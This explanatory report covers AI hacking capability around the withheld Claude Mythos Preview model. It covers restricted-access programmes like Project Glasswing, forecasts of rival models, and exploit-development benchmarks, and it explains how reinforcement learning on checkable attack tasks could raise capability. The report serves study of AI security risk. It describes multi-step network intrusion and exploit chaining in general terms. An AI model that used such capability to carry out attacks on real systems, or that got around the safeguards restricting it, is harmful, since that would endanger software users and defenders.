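# Will AI hacking ability keep jumping with each new model, and does withholding one model stop its spread?

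## What was withheld in April 2026, and what was forecast?

On 7 April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that writes text and computer code in response to written instructions. Anthropic chose not to offer it to the public because it could find weaknesses in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Only selected organisations could use it, and only for defence. The decision raised the questions of whether the next models, from Anthropic or anyone else, will make a similar leap in hacking ability, and whether withholding one model makes much difference while rivals build similar ones.

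### The announcement and Project Glasswing

Anthropic explained its reasoning in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could do severe damage with the same tool, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, so it wanted defenders to use the model first. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

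No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company stated in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Logan Graham, who heads the frontier red team that probes Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The public knew of the model before April only because security researchers had found a draft blog post about it in an unsecured data store in late March, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

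Anthropic gave out access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch members, besides Anthropic, were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network-equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members were to search for security flaws in their own products and in open-source software, the freely reusable code on which much commercial software depends. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for members to run the model. It also committed $4 million in donations, with $2.5 million going to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.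 It promised a public report within 90 days.

IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October, it opened a verification programme with three access tiers. Security professionals can apply to the programme, and Glasswing members move into it.

Many defenders were left out of the launch group. Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic's terms already barred companies under Chinese or Russian control from all its models, and that independent researchers who report flaws to software companies for a fee could use only public models. The think tank IAPS noted in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that the group also appeared to lack the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell,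 whose products run power grids and water plants. The arrangement was meant to create a defender window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability and attackers do not. Organisations outside the group had no such window, although they benefit when a member repairs software they use.

### What the model does, and how testers measure it

An agentic cyber task is a hacking or security task that a model carries out itself over many steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds. Asking a chatbot whether ten lines of code look safe doesn't count. An example that does is a company giving a model its whole payroll program and asking it to find any security weakness. The model reads files, runs the program, drops the guesses that turn out wrong, and has a report ready by morning. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes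 Anthropic's red team using Mythos Preview in roughly this way, giving it one paragraph of instructions and then letting it work for hours without human intervention.

Two skills matter most here. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an outsider crash any machine running it. Exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model combined several flaws in Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, to let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of the machine.

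The research group Epoch AI stresses that an attacker must both find a flaw and turn it into a working attack, and that a model can have the first skill without the second. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that countless programs use to play video, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Demonstrating that a flaw is real shows the software's owner what to repair, but it doesn't establish that anyone could do harm with it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) centres its tests on this distinction.

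Testers cannot let a model attack real companies, so they build exercises. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a short string of characters, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable practice system, for example in a locked file on a mock web server. The model scores by returning the flag, which it should be able to get only by breaking in. Each challenge tests one or a few skills.

The UK government's AI Security Institute built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for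 setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

The forecasts also depend on how developers train such models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agentic training is a form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt takes many steps and the reward depends on finishing the task. For example, a developer might give the model a broken program and tools for editing and running code, then reward it only if the program passes its tests at the end. The developer doesn't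 have to write out the correct steps in advance. Kourabi and Patel (2026), two industry analysts, wrote in January that the leading laboratories were concentrating on putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. Their best example was OpenAI, which they said had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

### Ways of keeping a model back

Developers can withhold a model in several ways, which differ in who can use the model and whether the developer can later reverse the decision. The opposite is to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

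The strictest form of withholding is not to release the model, so that it runs only inside the company. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview this way on 24 February. Outsiders cannot send questions to such a model, whereas nobody needs permission to run an open-weight model.

Under restricted access, a developer releases a model only to selected users and keeps it on its own servers. Examples include Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The developer can monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, at least one group still got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

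A developer can also choose general release with safeguards, in which anyone may use the model but filters and trained refusals restrict its most dangerous abilities. Some developers combine this with restricted access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 to the public with guardrails and gives vetted security workers a version with fewer. Such protection lasts only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* warns that users can easily strip the guardrails from a powerful open-weight model.

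Delayed release means that everyone gets the model, but later. The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI temporarily withheld in 2019 (Scientific American, *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*). A developer can delay release for everyone or give defenders early access. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this choice as a mathematical game in *The Oracle's Gambit* and find that a full embargo leaves attackers and defenders equally equipped, while an early release to defenders gives them a lead. A developer releasing open weights can choose the timing only once, because it cannot call back parameters that people have already copied. Glasswing restricted access with a view to delayed release, at least for later models of the same class.

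### The forecast of another jump

The first forecast is that successor models will show another capability jump because developers are concentrating on agentic training. Successor models are the next models, or later versions of the same one, from any leading developer. A capability jump is a gain clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date.

Few people in April put it quite so strongly. Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to think that Mythos Preview marked a plateau, and expected models "trained by us and by others" to keep improving at both vulnerability research and exploit development. IAPS also thought a plateau unlikely, and cited a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months earlier. Both forecasts would hold if capabilities kept growing steadily along the existing curve.

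Four days after the announcement, a blogger who works on training models argued in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that reinforcement learning could cause a jump in hacking ability. In the blogger's view, this method tends to produce sudden large gains in whatever skill a developer targets, and it suits hacking unusually well because checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than carrying one out. The blogger suspected that Anthropic had used it on hacking for the first time, and feared that developers would now compete on hacking scores. The essay warns that it is highly speculative and draws on no inside information.

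In Anthropic's own account, by contrast, Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, and that they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If direct training caused the jump, other developers can choose whether to repeat it, but if the jump was a by-product, any developer that builds a better coding assistant may also make it better at hacking, whether or not they intend to.

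The forecast fails if successor models score on or below the earlier trend when given the same tasks and the same token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt). It could also be right about a jump but wrong about the cause, for example if the jump came mainly from a much larger pretrained model. Flat scores are not always evidence against the forecast, because Mythos Preview had already come close to full marks on most of Anthropic's older tests, leaving little room to measure further gains.

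### The forecast that others will follow

The second forecast is that other developers will release comparable systems regardless of what one company withholds. This is diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond the first developer and its chosen users.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in a video on the day of the announcement that "more powerful models are going to come from us and from others." Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* gave the simplest reason to expect this: if the hacking skill came from general improvements, every other laboratory was pursuing the same improvements. Just Security concluded that restricting release "only buys time".

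In April Graham told Axios that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. On 22 May Cheng and colleagues, who work with Graham on the red team, wrote that they expected Mythos-level models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. The May forecast is bolder because it allows less time and requires wide availability. A rival could fulfil Graham's forecast by releasing a model to only a few dozen vetted customers.

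Outsiders mostly tried instead to predict when attackers or the general public would have such a model themselves. IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and concluded that adversaries could reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* predicted that existing open-weight models, given similar training, would probably reach that level within a year. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip considered one to two years more realistic.

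Graham's version fails if no other developer has released a model good enough for the same purposes by the end of October 2027. The red team's version fails if only vetted users have access to a model of that level in late May 2027. Both deadlines fall after December 2026, so events up to then can confirm the forecasts early but cannot refute them. The red team's version has another weakness as a test of diffusion, because Anthropic alone could make it come true by selling a model of this class to the general public.

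The strong form of the forecast, which includes the words "whatever one company withholds", could be wrong even if rivals build comparable models. Rivals might follow Anthropic's example and withhold their models too. Or they might depend on copying. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have caught up with American models partly through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that lets few people query its model gives copiers fewer outputs to train on. In either case, Anthropic's decision would have slowed the spread.

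## How large was the jump, and was it a break from the trend?

Mythos Preview counts as a capability jump only if it did clearly better than the earlier trend predicted for April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and had estimated how fast it was growing before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored well above AISI's trend line. It is harder to say how far above, and the evidence of a jump is much stronger for turning flaws into attacks than for finding them.

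### How AISI measures the trend

AISI expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI described the method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in mid-May 2026.

The method starts with a collection of self-contained tasks. In each, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, such as a website. Each task is labelled with how long it would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

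AISI then runs a model on the whole collection and works out the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes of a human expert's working time. The model itself may take more or less time. It can also complete some longer tasks, but it fails at them more often.

Each attempt has a token budget of 2.5 million. This is small, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges. The fixed cap lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms, but it understates what they can do. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found out how much a budget can matter when it made its own time-horizon study with ten security professionals and 291 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's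 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress. (Its horizons are longer than AISI's partly because it used a 50% success rate.)

In the last step, AISI takes the most capable models of each period and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

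H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI put D at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. The first estimate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by almost 6.

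AISI had few models to fit, so it recalculated the trend leaving out one model at a time. The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The trend was therefore already steep before AISI tested Mythos Preview, and AISI had already revised it upwards once.

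### Off the end of the scale

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a little over six months before it announced Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 minutes, a trend with a 4.7-month doubling time would reach 16 × 2^(6.3/4.7), or about 40 minutes, by April 2026. The older 8-month doubling time gives about 28 minutes.

The six longest tasks in AISI's collection would each take a human expert between eight and twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

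One weakness of the example is that Sonnet 4.5 may not lie on the fitted line. The line runs through the middle of a series of models, and a competitor may have been stronger than Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If the line was at 32 minutes that month, twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the trend would predict about 80 minutes for April. For the trend to predict eight hours, the line would need to have been at more than three hours in September, about twelve times Sonnet 4.5's horizon.

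The test cannot establish that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of eight or twelve hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, AISI needs tasks long enough that the model fails fairly often, and it had none. Its estimates for both models therefore have very wide margins of error at the upper end. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all.

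The lower end is uncertain too. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. Errors in the timings alone would not remove the gap, because even if experts could do the work in half the time, the tasks would still take four to six hours each, far more than 80 minutes. The six may also happen to suit AI models unusually well, since some jobs that take people all day are easy for a machine. That possibility is more serious, and only testing models on more long tasks would settle it.

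### Whole attacks on a simulated network

AISI's cyber ranges are harder than the separate tasks because each step depends on earlier ones. In the 32-step "The Last Ones", the model starts without passwords and must cross about 20 machines to reach a protected database. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, or versions saved at different stages of development. The first completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

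AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and AISI's mid-May post gives 3 of 10. AISI does not explain the change. The later figure is the one to use, but a difference of one run in ten means very little. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so chance could even explain the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones.

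The size of the jump also depends on the scoring method. The first checkpoint raised the best result on The Last Ones from no complete runs to three, but the change looks smaller when measured in steps. The AI Security Institute found that this checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Models can improve steadily for months without finishing an attack, and then appear to leap when one first finishes.

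Mythos Preview had two checkpoints, which explains an early disagreement about whether the model was special. On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both were well ahead of GPT-5.4, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 48.6%. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict its model, since GPT-5.5 was already on sale. But such comparisons used the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. Epoch AI identifies the stronger one as the version that Project Glasswing members received, and notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

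### Turning known flaws into attacks

Two academic tests published in May 2026 measure exploit development, and both were hard enough to separate the leading models. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws that Google had already repaired in V8, the software that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and Edge. Each model received a flawed version of V8, a description of the flaw and the repair, and had to build a working attack with V8's normal defences switched on.

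The test scores each model by how far it gets through a series of stages. The model first has to make the faulty code run, then trigger the flaw, then gain some control inside V8. Next it has to get past the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the program's memory. At the final stage, it can run any code it likes. A program checks every stage, so a model cannot earn points just by claiming success. Each model had three tries at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per try. A turn is one round of thinking and one action. For three of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage.

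| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the faulty code run | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran any code it liked | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The lead is moderate at the second stage and very large at the top. Lee and Brumley also ran a variant in which the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, sent the model reminders during the run. In that variant, Mythos Preview reached the top on 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues count 21 of 41 flaws on which it reached the top in at least one of the two variants, while no other model did so on any flaw with the same harness. GPT-5.5 reached the top on one flaw with OpenAI's own harness, which shows that the shared harness held it back a little.

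The difference in spending is a possible objection to this comparison, because a run cost about $204 on average with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7. Every model had the same 300-turn limit, but this did not equalise spending. The weaker models often stalled with many turns left, so the turn limit alone does not explain their weaker results.

The second test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). For each flaw, the model receives an input that triggers it and has two hours to turn that input into a working attack. In the main experiment, with standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

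This tenfold difference exaggerates the jump for the field as a whole. The best earlier model from any company was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which AISI had also tested by the time of its April report on Mythos Preview. It succeeded on 54, and Mythos Preview tripled that score. GPT-5.5 reached 120, and on the Linux kernel it beat Mythos Preview by 22 successes to 12. Opus 4.7 reached only 7, fewer than its predecessor, because it often labeled a flaw unusable early and stopped. A low score can therefore result from stopping too early as well as from a lack of skill.

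Wang and colleagues found that extending the time limit to six hours did not help Opus 4.6, which stopped making progress after the first 30 minutes, at about 15 successes. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

They also repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on. 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 attacks still worked, as did 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 and 3 of GPT-5.4's 54. No other model's attacks worked. The defences stopped most of the attacks, including almost all of those by older models, so Mythos Preview's relative lead grew under these more realistic conditions.

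Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the transcripts to the authors, who verified them. On ExploitGym, it ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, gave Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions, and used only a Claude model to judge whether a success had exploited the intended flaw. These differences make the gap between 157 and 120 less certain, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 157 and 15, or the results on ExploitBench, where a program did the scoring.

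### Months ahead of the trend

To measure the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on exploit development, into one index that places models on a common scale even if they did not all take the same tests. It then drew a straight line through the leading scores since early 2025 and calculated when the line would reach each new model's score.

By this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A model on the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably above the trend. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is less certain.

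The AISI example suggests a bigger jump. If Mythos Preview's time horizon were eight hours, the 4.7-month curve would not reach that level until between April and September 2027, depending on whether it started from 32 or 16 minutes. That would put the model 12 to 17 months ahead. Epoch AI's estimate is a better guide to the overall size of the jump, because it does not depend on six tasks or on a horizon that AISI could not measure. It is still uncertain, partly because most of the gain came from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, an Anthropic test in which models try to steal simulated funds from smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of the ExploitGym flaws could be exploited at all. It assumed 65%, but says that any figure from 50% up gives similar results.

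Not every test shows a break. On a new version of SCONE-bench with 12 recent thefts, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds and the next best model took $20 million. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a continuation of the existing trend among Anthropic's models, whose simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5.

### Undefended networks

Sceptics object that nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks, and AISI listed the same limitation in a later report on open-weight models. The objection matters more for judging the danger to well-run companies than for judging the size of the jump, because every earlier model faced the same undefended networks and none finished. Active defenders might still shrink the difference between old and new models, for example by catching them all at the first step. ExploitGym gives some reason to doubt this, since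 Mythos Preview's lead widened with defences on, but those defences were protections built into software, not people responding to an attack. AISI has been developing harder ranges, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest one by December 2026.

### Finding flaws

The case for a jump is much weaker in vulnerability discovery. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a known flaw, so neither tests whether it could have found one. Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code on which the best models weren't already scoring near the maximum. The closest is a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw and at least make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. That 15.2-point gap is small compared with the gap on ExploitBench, though it may have been wider in April,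 since Opus 4.8 is a later model.

The best-known sceptical evidence comes from curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and an earlier post on the same blog, both by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describe a scan of the project's roughly 178,000 lines of code by someone with access to Mythos Preview. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

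Stenberg also explained why curl was a hard test. Other AI tools had scanned the code over the previous eight to ten months and led to between 200 and 300 fixes, so the easier flaws were already gone. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. However, by the time of the later post, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and only one came from the first Mythos Preview scan. This suggests that the scan missed flaws that other people could find, many of them with the help of AI. But this was a single scan of one unusually well-checked project, and Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do much better elsewhere.

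AISLE, a company that finds and repairs software flaws with AI, tested whether weak models could find what Mythos Preview had found. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company gave eight small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the whole problem.

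These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code, which in a real search means choosing among thousands of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the same criticism and adds that the models received hints about what to look for. Recognising a flaw is also of little use if a model also reports flaws in safe code. When AISLE gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one correctly called it safe in all three runs, and three reported a flaw every time. Fort acknowledges these limits and says the experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. He argues that a well-designed system around the model can choose the code and filter out false alarms. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but it has also made more than 180 externally confirmed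 discoveries with a range of models.

The security executive Phil Venables said in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that companies without access to Mythos Preview "found a ton of vulnerabilities" by running publicly available models on their own code. Mythos Preview may still be better at finding flaws, but Epoch AI thinks its advantage lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by building an attack. That could save human reviewers a great deal of work, but it is a smaller claim than a leap in the ability to find flaws.

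The jump in exploit development is well supported. Different groups found it in their tests, it is largest at the stages where earlier models scored nothing, and part of it remains when the testers switch defences on. Seven months ahead of the trend is a reasonable central estimate, though three months or a year would also fit the evidence. In May, AISI left open whether the jump was also the start of a faster trend. Two models from different companies exceeded the old trend, which makes a peculiarity of one model a less likely explanation. But AISI tested them within weeks of each other, too close together to show how steep a new trend would be.

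## Why would agentic training produce another jump?

The forecast of another jump rests on an argument about how developers train their models, because two models above the old trend are not enough to show whether the next one will be above it too. The argument has five premises. First, a program can check whether an attack worked, so hacking suits reinforcement learning. Second, training on ordinary programming and other long tasks also makes models better at hacking. Third, on a task with many steps, small gains in reliability at each step produce large gains in the overall success rate. Fourth, newer models make better use of large token budgets. Fifth, developers are still increasing agentic training. Each premise has some evidence, and together they make a good case that hacking ability will keep growing, but a weaker case that any particular release will beat the trend.

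### Hacking tasks that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a large training run makes far too many attempts for people to grade. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives figures for two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 in all, before the training procedure adjusted its parameters.

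The results of hacking tasks are often easy to check reliably. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model succeeds only if it returns a hidden string. When a program mishandles memory, testers have tools that detect the error as it happens. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent 112 such flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, and that all of them were real.

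Xiaomi built its security tasks on checks of this kind. It took known flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that has found tens of thousands of confirmed flaws by feeding random input to open-source programs and watching for crashes. In each task, the model receives a program and a description of one flaw, and must construct an input that triggers it. A complex program may crash in dozens of ways, so the check accepts an input only if it causes the right type of crash in the right place in the code. Xiaomi rejected two other checks because their errors would have trained the model in the wrong direction. An AI judge gave different verdicts on the same answer, and comparing the flawed program with its repaired version gave wrong results whenever the repair was incomplete.

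Academic researchers have trained security agents on a much smaller scale. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 old competition challenges into practice systems and had two existing models attempt them. They then trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 to imitate 486 of the successful attempts, which raised scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three sets of challenges outside the training data. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts.

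*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) reports a larger gain from reinforcement learning proper. The agent practiced on puzzles from a program that generated more than 5,000 cryptography challenges. After training, it solved 88% of unseen puzzles at least once in eight tries, up from 35%. The approach also works for defensive analysis. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn messy threat reports into standard records, which a program can check, and raised the average score on 12 tests by 15.8 points.

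It is less clear how far such gains transfer, because the models were tested on the same kinds of cryptography puzzles and competition challenges they had trained on. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a small model trained to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. Ten of its twelve test scenarios involved types of weakness that also appeared in training.

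Xiaomi's results are a better test, because some of its benchmarks require more than the skill it trained directly. The table gives scores out of 100 for the company's previous Pro model and its two new models.

| Test | What the model must do | Previous Pro | New Flash | New Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex flaw, given a bug report | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
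| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards a working attack | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Build a working attack | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

The gain is largest on the trained skill and smaller on tests further from it. The new Pro model gained 54 points on CyberGym and about 18 on ExploitGym, so some skill seems to transfer to building attacks. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the security tasks, because Xiaomi also changed other parts of the training between the two generations.

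### Skill carried over from ordinary coding

Security tasks made up only 4% of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, compared with 68% for programming, so some of the gain may well have come from programming. Anthropic gives the same explanation for Mythos Preview, saying it did not explicitly train the model to develop exploits. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This is plausible because both require reading unfamiliar code, guessing what is wrong with it, and running it to find out.

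Mythos Preview's other results fit this account. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in the system card on many tests, not only those for security. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions, states that its lead over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between earlier releases. OpenAI had earlier seen something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that became its first launch treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

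After testing GPT-5.5, AISI also came to see hacking skill as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder. If so, more increases could follow quickly, because every leading developer is trying to build a better coding agent.

However, Anthropic's statement does not rule out training on some security tasks. A developer can include such tasks in a broad training mix, as Xiaomi did, without aiming to produce a model that builds attacks. Outsiders cannot inspect the mix Anthropic used.

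Models trained specifically for security offer a rough comparison. The best one from Zhuo and colleagues, with 32 billion parameters, learned from just 486 practice runs and solved 31.9% of its test challenges, which were similar to those it had practised, at the first try. That put it roughly level with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that had produced some of the practice runs. The gain was far smaller than the leap in Mythos Preview, but 486 runs is also very little training compared with Xiaomi's, which used 25,000 in each step.

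General and specialised training may also reinforce each other. Xiaomi discards any task on which all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, because its training procedure works by comparing better and worse attempts. Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred tries. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 92% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, and a developer would gain very little from training the model on them. At 10%, only about 19% would contain none.

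Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the Firefox test. A developer with a model at that level could therefore train it directly and productively on many exploit tasks, which was hardly true of Opus 4.6. This is probably the best reason to expect an unusually large gain after Mythos Preview, but it is an inference from how the training works, and none of these studies measured the effect.

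### Reliability over 32 steps

Suppose that an attack has n steps, that the model gets through each one with probability p, and that every step must succeed. If the steps are independent, the probability of finishing is:

P = pⁿ

On AISI's 32-step network, the earlier version of Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%, per step. The newer version finished in 6 of 10, which implies 98.4%. Improving by about two percentage points per step is enough to double the number of completed attacks.

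| Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Chance of finishing 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 52% | 8% |
| 99% | 72% | 28% |

The same arithmetic connects reliability to time horizons. If a model has a small chance f of failing each step, it can complete a chain of about 0.22/f steps with 80% reliability. That is six steps at the earlier version's failure rate of 3.7%, and 14 at the newer version's 1.6%. Each time developers halve the failure rate, the number of steps the model can complete doubles, so halving it at regular intervals is enough to produce an exponential trend.

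Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent. If a model had a 96.3% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, it would complete about 18 on average before failing or finishing. AISI measured an average of 22 for the earlier version, so its unsuccessful runs got further than the formula predicts. A few hard steps late in the attack may have caused many of the failures. If so, a model that learned to get past one or two of them could double its completion rate without becoming more reliable on the other steps.

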